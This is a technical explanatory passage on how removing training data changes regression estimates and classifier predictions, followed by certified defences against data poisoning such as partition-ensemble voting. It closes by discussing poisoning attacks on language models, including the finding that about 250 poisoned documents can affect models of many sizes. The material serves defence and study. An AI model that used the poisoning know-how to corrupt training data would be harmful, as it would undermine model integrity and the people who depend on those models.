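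| Point | Score at η = 0 | Score at η = 0.70 | Score at η = 1.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4.7 | 5.125 |
| B | 3 | 3.7 | 4.125 |
| C | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7 |
| D | 2 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| E | −11.5 | −10.1 | −9.25 |

The first round is the same as ranking by w and selects A and B, whose ratio is 0.70. At η = 0.70, C and D score highest, and their ratio is 1.125. They score highest again at η = 1.125, so the method stops.

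The method can safely stop there because C and D's scores add up to 13.5, which equals ηT. No other pair has a higher total, so no pair has a ratio above 1.125. In general, each new set has a higher ratio than the one before until the method reaches the maximum, which it must do because there are only finitely many sets.

### How it performs

Konrad and Kuschnig first checked the algorithm on simulated datasets with up to 50 points and budgets of up to three, which are small enough for a computer to try every set. The algorithm found the best set in every one of more than 10,000 runs for each type of data, while greedy selection sometimes missed it.

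It is also fast, taking less than 0.2 seconds on a million points with a budget of 100,000. With a billion points and a budget of 100 million, it took about fifteen minutes. Across all sizes in the main benchmark, it took a median of three rounds and never more than six.

They then returned to the seven microcredit trials and found that dropping 15 households is enough to change the sign of the estimate in every trial. In Mongolia, it had taken 16 using Broderick and colleagues' ranking. Greedy selection usually came close to the largest possible change, but often with different households from the best set, because the best set of k + 1 households need not contain the best set of k. In the five-point example, the best single point is A, which isn't in the best pair.

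This usually made greedy selection's results only slightly worse. The exception was the search for households whose removal would lower the Mongolian estimate. At one budget the best set changed substantially, and because greedy selection can't put back a household it has removed, its results fell further below the best possible at larger budgets.

Another application predicts how similar two sentences are, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 5,749 training pairs. The model has one variable, a similarity score from a language model's internal representations. It predicted 0.81 for one very similar pair, and Konrad and Kuschnig could push that prediction above 1 by removing training data. They call the sensitivity substantial, but the model seems fairly robust, because they had to remove 2,545 pairs, or 44 per cent of the data, even though they chose the pairs that would change the prediction most.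 For a moderately similar pair, they had to remove 73 per cent.

### When the other coefficients must be refitted

Most regressions have control variables, such as age or income. The usual way to isolate one coefficient is to residualise the data, which means predicting both the treatment and the outcome from the controls and keeping only the parts left over. The slope of a line fitted to these residuals is the treatment's coefficient in the full regression.

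Konrad and Kuschnig regress out the controls once, on all the data, and then keep the residuals fixed. Their algorithm is exact for that fixed-residual problem. But if an analyst removes the points and reruns the full regression, the controls' coefficients change, and so do the residuals.

Even an intercept can make a large difference. The five points from the cancellation example, (−2, 10), (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, −60), give a slope of −14. If we remove the last point and keep the residualised data fixed, the ratio formula gives a slope of −6.7. Refitting both the slope and the intercept gives −3.

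The error is much smaller when the removed points are a tiny part of a large dataset. Konrad and Kuschnig prove that, for a fixed budget and under conditions on the data, their ratio approaches the value it would have if the true relation to the controls were known. However, this guarantee applies in the limit where G hardly changes and the ratio becomes additive, so simple ranking would also work there. The guarantee is also stronger for the size of the effect than for which points produce it. In simulations with up to 10,000 points, the estimated effects were close to the true ones, but the algorithm reliably found the right set only when it stood out clearly from the others.

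For a trial that simply compares two groups, the problem can be solved exactly, even with full refitting. The way to lower the difference between the treated and untreated averages is to remove the treated households with the highest outcomes and the untreated households with the lowest. That leaves only the choice of how many to remove from each group, and a budget of k removals can be split in k + 1 ways. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives an exact algorithm for this case that handles millions of points, and uses it to find the smallest set whose removal changes the sign of the estimated effect in each of the seven microcredit trials.

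These exact results apply to the estimate, not its standard error. So 15 is still only an upper limit on the smallest number of households that must be removed to turn the Mexican result into a significant benefit.

### Solvers and certified bounds

For regressions with several variables, Freund and Hopkins use Gurobi, the optimisation program in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Gurobi divides the possible coefficient values into regions and calculates a lower bound on how many points must be dropped to move the coefficients into each region. It discards any region whose bound is at least the size of the smallest set found so far, and divides the others further.

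This produces an upper bound, the size of an actual set that changes the sign, and a lower bound, a size below which provably no set can change it. If the bounds are equal, the problem is solved. Ranking and greedy selection give only upper bounds.

Some researchers have overlooked this. One study of incarceration in the American South, with 504 observations and 48 variables, reported that at least 19 per cent of the data would have to be removed to change its conclusion. The figure came from the software for Broderick and colleagues' ranking. Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6 per cent was enough. A study of democracy and economic growth, with 3,895 observations and 211 variables, reported a minimum of 5 per cent, but Freund and Hopkins found that about 3 per cent was enough.

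On a laptop, their approach handles about 10,000 points with 10 to 100 variables, or about 1,000 points with 100 to 1,000 variables. But at these sizes it mostly finds sets without proving that no smaller ones exist, and in both of the studies above it gave no useful lower bound. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it also missed several sets that adaptive greedy selection found.

The certificates are much better with two variables. In regressions that predict Boston house prices from two features, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was below 1 per cent in 94 per cent of cases. Moitra and Rohatgi's earlier algorithms achieved this in only 8 per cent of cases, although they could already certify that some of the conclusions would still hold if half the data were removed.

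With four variables, the solver fails even on easy cases. Freund and Hopkins generated 1,000 points with a strong linear trend and no outliers, and Gurobi couldn't prove that reversing the trend would require dropping even one point. A different algorithm, based on eigenvalues, proved that it would require dropping at least 10 per cent of them, so the solver's failure there doesn't mean that the problem is intractable. However, the eigenvalue method relies on well-behaved artificial data and didn't improve the bounds on any of the real datasets. Rubinstein and Hopkins have also worked on such bounds.

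### More influence than chance would produce

An analyst who has found the most influential set exactly still needs a way to judge whether its influence is unusual. Konrad and Kuschnig's 2025 significance test compares the largest effect of any set with the maxima that ordinary samples would produce. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes maxima, such as the worst flood in a century.

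The heavier the data's tails, the larger an effect must be to count as excessive. If extreme values are rare, the maximum effect varies little from sample to sample, so an effect that would be ordinary for household profits can be suspicious.

The exact algorithm makes the test more reliable. If greedy selection misses the most influential set, the analyst compares too small an effect with the distribution of true maxima, and may conclude that nothing is wrong. When the test finds excessive influence, the analyst still has to examine the points. Konrad and Kuschnig note that the cause could be contaminated data, a badly specified model, or a subgroup that really does respond differently.

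## Removing training examples to flip one classification

A classifier outputs a category, so a small change in its internal scores usually leaves the output unchanged. Suppose an automatic grader has marked an essay below an A. The task is to find the smallest number k of training examples whose removal would move the retrained grader's output across the decision threshold to an A. This reverses the original selection problem, which fixes the budget k and looks for the set of examples with the largest effect.

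As with the 15 households in the Mexican trial, the size of a set that flips the answer after retraining is only an upper bound on the smallest k, because the search may have missed a smaller set. A failed search is even less informative, because with two classes a flipping set nearly always exists. If every training example of the predicted class is removed, the retrained model will predict the other class.

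### Text classifiers

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for such sets in five two-class text datasets. They used regularised logistic regression, which has a single best solution. Its inputs were either word counts or numerical representations from BERT, an early language model.

Their simpler method, which they developed independently, is nearly the same as Broderick and colleagues' ranking for regressions. It selects training examples in order of their estimated influence on the predicted probability until the summed estimates cross the threshold.

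A second method then tries to shrink the set. It approximates the model trained without the examples in the set, re-estimates their influence at the new parameters, and keeps only as many as still seem necessary to flip the classification. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

The table gives results for the second method. Results using word counts come before the slash, and those using BERT after it. The percentages are shares of all test items.

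| Task | Training examples | Set found | Flip confirmed by retraining | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 78% / 79% | 78% / 72% | 151 / 303 |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 12% / 9% | 11% / 8% | 134 / 135 |
| Emotions | 9,025 | 91% / 83% | 91% / 71% | 345 / 327 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 67% / 53% | 60% / 44% | 415 / 239 |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 99% / 90% | 91% / 68% | 177 / 569 |

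Removing the set almost always flips the prediction, as Yang and colleagues write, when the classifier uses word counts, but with BERT about a quarter of the sets for tweets failed the check. There, the simpler method's larger sets flipped 73 per cent of all predictions, compared with 68 per cent for the shrunken sets. Shrinking made the sets 31 to 72 per cent smaller but left them only just large enough according to the estimate, so a small error is enough to make one fail.

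Flipping sets existed for the other essays too, but the method missed them because its summed estimates never reached the threshold, even after it had gone through all the training data. The low figures for essays therefore don't mean that the other grades were robust.

Yang and colleagues hoped that people could use these sets of training examples to contest decisions. In one case, human graders had given an A to an essay about a brave cyclist, but the model gave it a lower mark. Removing one training example, an essay about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the model's mark, and the student could argue that the memoir essay had nothing to do with hers. However, removing any of several different sets may flip the same prediction, so no one set is necessarily the reason for it.

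### Good rankings, low estimates

The method relies on summed influence scores, which in 2019 Koh and colleagues had compared with the results of retraining. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training examples, ranging in size from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data. Some groups contained examples that shared a feature, and others contained examples with a large influence on one test item. The rank correlations between estimated and actual effects were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were usually too small.

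For a group of c identical examples, they derived a close approximation for logistic regression:

effect of removing the group ≈ (sum of the scores) / (1 − ch).

This formula has the same form as the one for copies in linear regression. Here h is the example's leverage weighted by how uncertain the model is about it. With five copies and h = 0.1, the actual effect of removing all five is twice the sum of their scores.

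If the sum of the estimated effects is too low, the simple method removes more examples than it needs to, which would explain why so many of its sets could be made smaller. It may also reach the end of the list without crossing the threshold, as it did for most essays. The estimates can also be too high, as they were for the sets that failed the retraining check. Koh and colleagues constructed cases in which the estimated effect has the wrong sign. All their experiments used logistic regression, so they left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks.

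### Scores from 300,000 retrainings

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) learned their scores from retrained models instead of using the influence function. Their main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images.

1. Train a small neural network on a random half of the images. For each test image, record the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means that the network is wrong.
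2. Repeat this 300,000 times. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one processor, so the whole job takes about a week on a machine with eight.
3. For each test image, fit a linear model, margin ≈ θ₀ + Σ θ_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if training image i was in the random half and 0 if not. A penalty pushes the weights of irrelevant images to zero.

The fitted model, called a datamodel, is additive, so the k images with the largest weights are its predicted best set of k to remove. Ilyas and colleagues removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained several networks each time, and estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero. They added 20 per cent to that number as a precaution.

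The experiment covered 300 test images. For more than 90 per cent of them, networks retrained without the selected training images misclassified the test image on average. About half the test images needed 250 removals or fewer, or 0.5 per cent of the training data, though the paper's introduction gives a figure of under 200. A fifth needed fewer than 40, while the best alternative method had to remove over 600 to flip that many. Changing labels was more effective than removing images, since 35 wrong labels were enough to flip half the predictions.

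Training on random halves of the data may help with redundant images. Suppose a network classifies a test image correctly as long as its training data include at least one of two near-identical images. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so a score computed on the full data is zero for each. In random halves, each image's near-duplicate is missing about half the time, and the best linear fit gives each image a weight of 1/2. The two weights add up to 1, which equals the drop in correctness from removing both.

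This doesn't work as well for larger groups. With five copies, each gets a weight of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the weights sum to 5/16 instead of 1. Smaller random subsets would give the five copies more weight but overstate the effect of removing a pair. That may partly explain why Ilyas and colleagues found that different subset sizes worked best for different kinds of removal.

### One model or the average of many

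Two neural networks trained on the same data can classify a borderline image differently, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. If the classification flips after retraining, the removed examples may therefore not be the cause. The derivation of the influence function also assumes that training has a unique best solution. Neural networks don't have one, so influence estimates are much less reliable for them than for logistic regression.

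Datamodels predict the average over many training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, asked instead how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Let f be the output after retraining and f̂ the prediction of it. Averaged over training runs, the squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

The last term is the variation between runs, which no scoring method can reduce. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness.

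MAGIC treats training as a fixed chain of small updates and applies the chain rule backwards through every update, from the final output to the weight of each training example. This gives the exact derivative, which earlier methods could only approximate. When a random 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 was removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses averaged 0.96 for MAGIC, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. In tests on fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than guessing.

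Computing the scores for one test item takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes for CIFAR-10. This is manageable for someone contesting a single decision, but thousands of test items would take a lot of computation. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation for many items by running the backward pass on well-chosen combinations of them and estimating the individual scores from the results.

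MAGIC still predicts the effect of removing a set by adding up its members' scores, which leaves out interactions between examples. Its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, up to 20 per cent. They removed examples at random and did not test whether removing the highest-scoring ones flips a prediction.

### What the linear datamodeling score leaves out

The correlations for MAGIC are linear datamodeling scores, the usual measure of quality for such methods. To compute one, researchers retrain the model without each of many random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, then calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A correlation near 1 means the summed scores of the removed examples put the random removals in nearly the right order.

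This measure mainly tests whether the individual scores are right, as a simplified version analysed by Chen and colleagues shows. They replace the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation, and the actual change with the sum of the exact derivatives y_i, which leaves out interactions between training examples. For random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between the sums of the estimated scores ŷ_i and the sums of the y_i then equals the correlation between ŷ_i and y_i across all the training examples.

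Random removals seldom reveal interactions between training examples. If each removal takes out 1 per cent of the data, two particular examples are removed together about once in 10,000 removals, so the chance of this happening in 50 retrainings is about 0.5 per cent. A method could therefore score almost perfectly and still miss a pair of duplicates whose joint removal flips the prediction.

The most influential sets also lie far outside the range of random subsets. Suppose the scores of 50,000 training examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The summed score of 500 random examples has a standard deviation of about 22. The 500 highest scores add up to about 1,330, which is about 60 of those standard deviations above the mean. A linear estimate that works well for random subsets may be badly wrong for such an extreme set.

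Other tests focus on the highest-ranked items. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists brittleness, which the CIFAR-10 removals measured, as a separate criterion from the linear datamodeling score. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies a similar test to the sources in a language model's prompt, removing the k highest-scoring ones and measuring how much less likely the original response becomes.

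Ilyas and colleagues tested their datamodels on targeted removals. For each test image, they used five selection rules to choose 30 sets of 10 to 1,280 training images. The predicted and actual effects of removing these sets had a correlation of 0.96. This is much better evidence than random subsets can give, although some of the correlation probably comes from larger sets having larger effects, and the test covered only sets chosen by those five rules.

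### A term for each pair

Several methods from 2026 try to estimate the interactions directly. Heo and colleagues start from the usual estimate that removing training example i shifts the model's parameters by u_i/N, where N is the number of training examples and u_i = H⁻¹∇L(z_i, θ̂), as in the derivation of the influence function. Removing a set S shifts them by δ = (1/N) Σ u_i. Let f be the output of interest, usually the loss on test data, and H_f its matrix of second derivatives. Expanding f to second order gives

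change in f ≈ ∇fᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_f δ.

Substituting the sum for δ turns this into

(1/N) Σ ∇fᵀu_i + (1/2N²) Σ Σ u_iᵀH_f u_j.

The single sum is the ordinary influence estimate. The double sum is the interaction term and runs over all pairs in S, including each example paired with itself.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss f has a slope of 0.2 and a second derivative of 0.1, and removing either of two examples shifts the parameter by 1. Removing one raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Removing both shifts the parameter by 2 and raises the loss by 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, more than twice as much.

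In logistic regression, two similar examples usually reinforce each other in this way if they have the same label, and the pair's term is negative if their labels differ. Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on groups of examples chosen to be similar, a harder test than random groups. The estimate raised the rank correlation with retraining by up to 0.67.

However, the interaction term depends entirely on the curvature of f. A logistic regression's raw score for a test item, which decides the predicted class, is linear in the parameters, so H_f is zero and the estimate reduces to the ordinary sum. Duplicates amplified each other in the regression examples because removing data changes H, which Heo and colleagues keep fixed. For flipping a logistic classifier's raw score, their method would select the same examples as sorting.

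They apply it to choosing which data to keep. Adding examples instead of removing them reverses the sign of the ordinary estimate but not of the interaction term, so the effects of similar examples now overlap. Their adaptive greedy algorithm penalises each candidate for resembling the examples already chosen, but it has no proven guarantee.

One influence-based method was tested on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, by selecting examples from a pool of 5,000 and training a small network on them. It gave a lower test loss than random selection and the other influence-based methods. Ranking by ordinary influence did worse than random selection because, when few examples could be selected, it took most of its images from a few classes.

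For each of seven tasks, they also selected 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Their method averaged 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for ordinary influence ranking. It was best on five tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method scored 52.7, but choosing the examples most similar to the task gave 58.4.

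These results don't show that the method would find a small set of training examples whose removal flips a prediction. Someone choosing data to keep should avoid near-duplicates, but flipping a prediction may require removing a whole group of near-duplicates together.

### Splitting the group

*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, October 2026) addresses the change in H. An estimated effect near zero can mean that no member of a group matters, or that large effects cancel. The method divides the group into clusters whose members shift the parameters in similar ways, and estimates each cluster's shift separately. With equal weights, these shifts add up to the ordinary estimate. The method then chooses new weights to account for the curvature lost with the removed examples.

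For a regression line through the origin, this correction gives the exact effect with one cluster, because it subtracts the removed points from the denominator of the slope formula. Models with more parameters may need several clusters, since removing the same examples can amplify one part of the shift more than another.

Using two clusters instead of one gave better predictions of the size of the changes. The median R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for a logistic regression that distinguishes dogs from fish, with 30 per cent of its training data removed. For a neural network on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975. But Choi and colleagues compared their estimates with a mathematical stand-in for retraining, which keeps the new model close to the old one, rather than with actual retraining. They also removed random groups, so the results don't show how well the correction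 works for the most influential sets.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, returned to learning from retraining, but with a model that can represent interactions. Suppose a correct answer needs two facts, and two sources supply each one. With z_i equal to 1 if source i is present, the outcome is

(z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄).

No additive score can represent this, but a product of two short factors can. The method searches for such compact products instead of estimating a separate number for every possible combination.

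In a test with 24 blocks of training data, a small network was retrained on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. The prediction error was 89 per cent lower than with an ordinary linear datamodel. A computer could then check the predicted result of removing every possible combination of blocks, which would be impossible for 50,000 separate images.

### Deleting whole kinds of text

In November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*) tested MAGIC on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The models were tiny by current standards, with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of their training text came from the web, and the other half was worked examples, basic facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, calculations described in words, and short pieces of code.

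Over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the derivatives grew so large that 45 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivatives prevented this, but the linear datamodeling score was then only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 steps in the larger model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) found that part of the error in related methods also depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

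Even accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks of text correlated with the old one at 0.09 at most. Removing a set of blocks might therefore flip one model's answer but not that of another model trained on the same data.

Removing a whole kind of text had a clearer effect. Lee and colleagues took a partly trained model, removed an eighth of the training blocks and continued training, with three random seeds for each kind of removal. The models solved an average of 148 of 200 new problems after random removals, 144 after removal of the verbal calculations, 139 after removal of the code, 126 after removal of the basic facts and none after removal of the worked examples. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so the models may have lost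 the expected way of writing an answer as well as the ability to calculate it.

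## Certifying that no small set can change a prediction

Failing to find a small set of training examples that flips a prediction doesn't prove that none exists. This matters most when attackers can tamper with the training data, a threat called data poisoning. A defender wants a certificate of size r, a proof that no change to r or fewer training points alters a particular prediction. Changes include additions as well as removals, and an attacker could add any image, so trying every change is infeasible even for r = 1.

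### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Instead of analysing an ordinary model, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built one whose predictions are easy to certify.

1. Choose a fixed rule that assigns every possible data point to one of k parts by looking only at the point itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. Train a separate model on each part. Sort the data first and fix the random seeds, so that the same part always produces the same model.
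3. To classify something new, let the k models vote and output the class with the most votes.

The rule must ignore the rest of the dataset. If it assigned images to parts in rotation, removing the first image would shift every later one into a different part, and all k models might change.

With a rule of this kind, adding or removing one point changes only one part, and so at most one vote. A changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and the runner-up by at most two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains it. Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18. Seven changes could bring the vote to 25 each. If ties go to the original winner, the prediction survives, so the certificate is 7. If ties go to the other class, seven changes might be enough to flip the prediction and the certificate is only 6. In general,

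certificate = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner takes ties and 1 if not. With more than two classes, the smallest value over all the rivals counts.

Editing an existing point counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the edited version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 7 therefore covers only three edits.

The proof assumes that any change to a part can flip that part's vote, so the attacker's best plan is to make one change in each of several parts. These changes have equal effects that add up, so there is no need to search for the most damaging set.

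### Certified sizes on image datasets

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. In the table, the certified size is the largest number of changes for which at least half of all test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
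| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A vote among k models can never certify more than k/2 changes, so a large certificate requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model little to learn from. The vote can still be accurate on digits, where splitting the data into 3,000 parts gives each model about 20 images. Each model is then right only half the time, but the vote is right 93 per cent of the time. Photographs need more data, and even with only 50 parts the vote reaches just 70 per cent on CIFAR-10, where a good network trained on all the images exceeds 90 per cent. Splitting the data further lowers both the accuracy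 and the certificate.

The trade-off is much milder if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn visual features from all the images, without their labels, before it trains on the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this method certified robustness to 392 label changes on CIFAR-10 at 89 per cent accuracy.

Levine and Feizi took this to an extreme on the task of telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. Without their labels, the images fall into two clusters, so the labels are needed only to decide which cluster is which digit. Each of the 13,007 labels forms its own part and counts as one vote. The predictions are right for 95.5 per cent of test images, and all of those correct predictions would stay the same even if 5,952 labels, or 46 per cent of the data, were wrong.

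The certificate is so large because the task needs very few labels. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes more generally that if accurate prediction needs n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If the conjecture is true, partition ensembles come within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided their models learn from as few examples as possible.

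### When the parts overlap

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi use each training point in several models. For example, they might replace 50 models with 150. They would cut the data into 150 blocks and give each block to three models, so each model would still train on a fiftieth of the data. One change to the data would then affect 3 models out of 150, the same share as before. But one of the three may already vote for the runner-up, and two changed blocks may go to the same model, so the attacker often gains less from each change.

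To use this, the defender has to know the smallest number of blocks that feed enough models to flip the vote. This is the partial set cover problem, where each block is a set and the models it feeds are its elements. The task is to cover a given number of elements with as few sets as possible, whereas maximum coverage fixes the number of sets and maximises the number of elements covered.

The problem is NP-hard because we can turn any maximum coverage problem into such an ensemble. We create a block for each set and a model for each element, and train each model on the blocks for the sets that contain its element. We add models with no training data, whose votes never change, to set how many votes the attacker must flip. Then b changes can flip the prediction exactly when b sets can cover that many elements.

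Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, certify predictions that are numbers. Their ensemble outputs the median of its models' predictions, and the certificate is a number of training-data changes that cannot push the median above a chosen limit. Suppose five models predict 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the limit is 5.4. The median exceeds the limit only if at least two of the four lower predictions rise above it. If each change affects only one model, the certificate is therefore 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove that finding the largest valid certificate is NP-hard when the models share training data.

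The formula for the overlapping case has a small error. It counts the blocks needed to reach one model fewer than the attacker must reach. In the example, changing a single block that feeds two of the four models is enough to push the median over the limit, but the formula still certifies the prediction against one change. The certificate can be too large by one, but never by more, and the hardness result still holds.

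Greedy selection is risky for a defender here because it can overestimate how many changes an attacker needs. In the earlier six-person example, it took A first, although B and C together reached everyone. Now let A, B and C be blocks and the six people be models, all of which the attacker must reach. The greedy algorithm starts with A, which feeds four models, and ends up using all three blocks. This suggests that any two changes are safe, but changing B and C is enough to reach all six models, so the defender can safely tolerate only one change.

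The greedy algorithm's approximation guarantee can fix this. If each block is used to train at most d models, the algorithm never uses more than 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the smallest possible number of blocks. With d = 4, this factor is about 2.08. Since the algorithm used three blocks, the attacker needs at least 3/2.08 ≈ 1.44 blocks, which means at least two, so the defender can certify one change. With d = 17, a value from Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments, the factor is 3.44. They found that dividing by such factors usually lowers the certified number by more than accounting for overlap raises it.

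They therefore ran Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that researchers also used for regressions, on the cover problem with a 20-minute limit per prediction. Most runs either finished almost at once or hit the limit, and those that hit the limit still returned a valid bound.

The overlap helped more on some datasets than on others. In a life-expectancy dataset, with each model trained on a twenty-fifth of the data, it raised from 43 to 54 per cent the share of predictions that were both within three years of the truth and certified against ten changes. In a weather dataset, with each model trained on a three-thousandth of the data, the share certified against 1,200 changes stayed at 26 per cent, although the overlapping ensemble had five times as many models.

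Choosing the right rule for dividing the data can sometimes avoid overlap. In network data, one changed link might affect several parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses the features of the two linked nodes to assign each link to a single part, so a change again affects only one model.

### Why certificates can be far too small

A certificate is a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, and this bound can be very low. Counting votes assumes that a single change can make a model vote for anything, even if the model learned from a thousand examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the unit-cost assumption.

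They relax it by retraining each model repeatedly, leaving out a different one of its training points each time. If the prediction never crosses the limit, an attacker must remove at least two points to change that model's vote. In the 32 to 18 vote, with ties going to the winner, the attacker has to change eight votes. If each vote takes two removals, the attacker needs 16, and the certificate rises from 7 to 15.

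On the weather data, this raised the share of predictions certified against 1,200 changes from 26 to 55 per cent without any overlap. However, the new certificates cover only removals, and training took almost four hours on one processor core instead of about a minute. Ruling out every pair of removals would require retraining without each pair, which would take far longer.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, show how much vote counting can miss. They consider only label changes, and they use extremely wide neural networks trained in a way that makes each prediction a weighted sum of the training labels. With two classes, flipping a label then has a fixed effect whatever happens to the others, so sorting the labels by effect gives the exact number of flips needed to change a model's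 vote. (With more classes, finding the fewest flips that produce one particular class is NP-hard, but they compute upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide.)

The next step is to find the fewest label flips that would change the overall result. Moving a vote from the winning class to the runner-up closes the gap between them by two, and moving it to a third class closes the gap by one. Each move takes a known number of label flips, so choosing the combination with the fewest flips is a knapsack problem. Such problems are NP-hard in general, but this one is easy because the gap can't be larger than the number of models.

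With the CIFAR-10 training data split into 10 parts, half of the correctly classified images had certificates of at least 219 label changes. Counting votes among 10 models could certify at most 5. Splitting the data into 1,000 parts lowered the figure from 219 to 173.

In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. One reason is that an attacker has to corrupt only about half of an ensemble's models and can ignore the data used to train the others. These results are exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

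### Certifying ordinary training

Two other approaches don't rely on votes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poisoned data could push a model during gradient-based training. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind gives useless bounds after a few steps, especially with many classes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes certificates for standard training that are complete, meaning that if the method can't certify a prediction, a successful attack exists. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that an earlier exact method is practical only for a few hundred training points.

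Voting remains the most popular strategy, according to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026). Rose and Oprea train models on random samples of the data, with random noise added, and average their predictions. Their certificates can account for both how many examples an attacker may alter and how much the attacker may alter each one. An attacker who can make only slight alterations is easier to defend against.

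### Language models

Text is harder to certify than a single label, because changing one word can change every word after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have an ensemble of language models vote on each token (a word or piece of a word) before moving on to the next. They also distinguish a guarantee that the output won't change at all from a guarantee that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful output.

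In their largest test, they split 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each. For a typical request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

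Certificates were much weaker for models trained on people's preferences between answers, where Ghitu and Wicker split the training data into only 20 parts. Ordinary voting certified the first token against nine changes for 10 to 46 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes between the two leading options. This raised the certified share to between 42 and 62 per cent without retraining.

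Ghitu and Wicker also ran a known poisoning attack that altered a tenth of the preference data. That many changes would reach all 20 parts, so vote counting could not certify any prediction. The attack's highest success rate still fell from 49 per cent against a single model to below 6 per cent against the ensemble.

All of these certificates cover fine-tuning and assume that the model's pretraining data was clean. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, however much clean data they were trained on. There appears to be no certificate for pretraining data at that scale.

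A partition ensemble would need at least 500 models, all in agreement, to certify that 250 changes to the training data cannot change a prediction. If the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in that study were divided equally among them, each would get 520 million. At the same ratio of data to parameters, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original.
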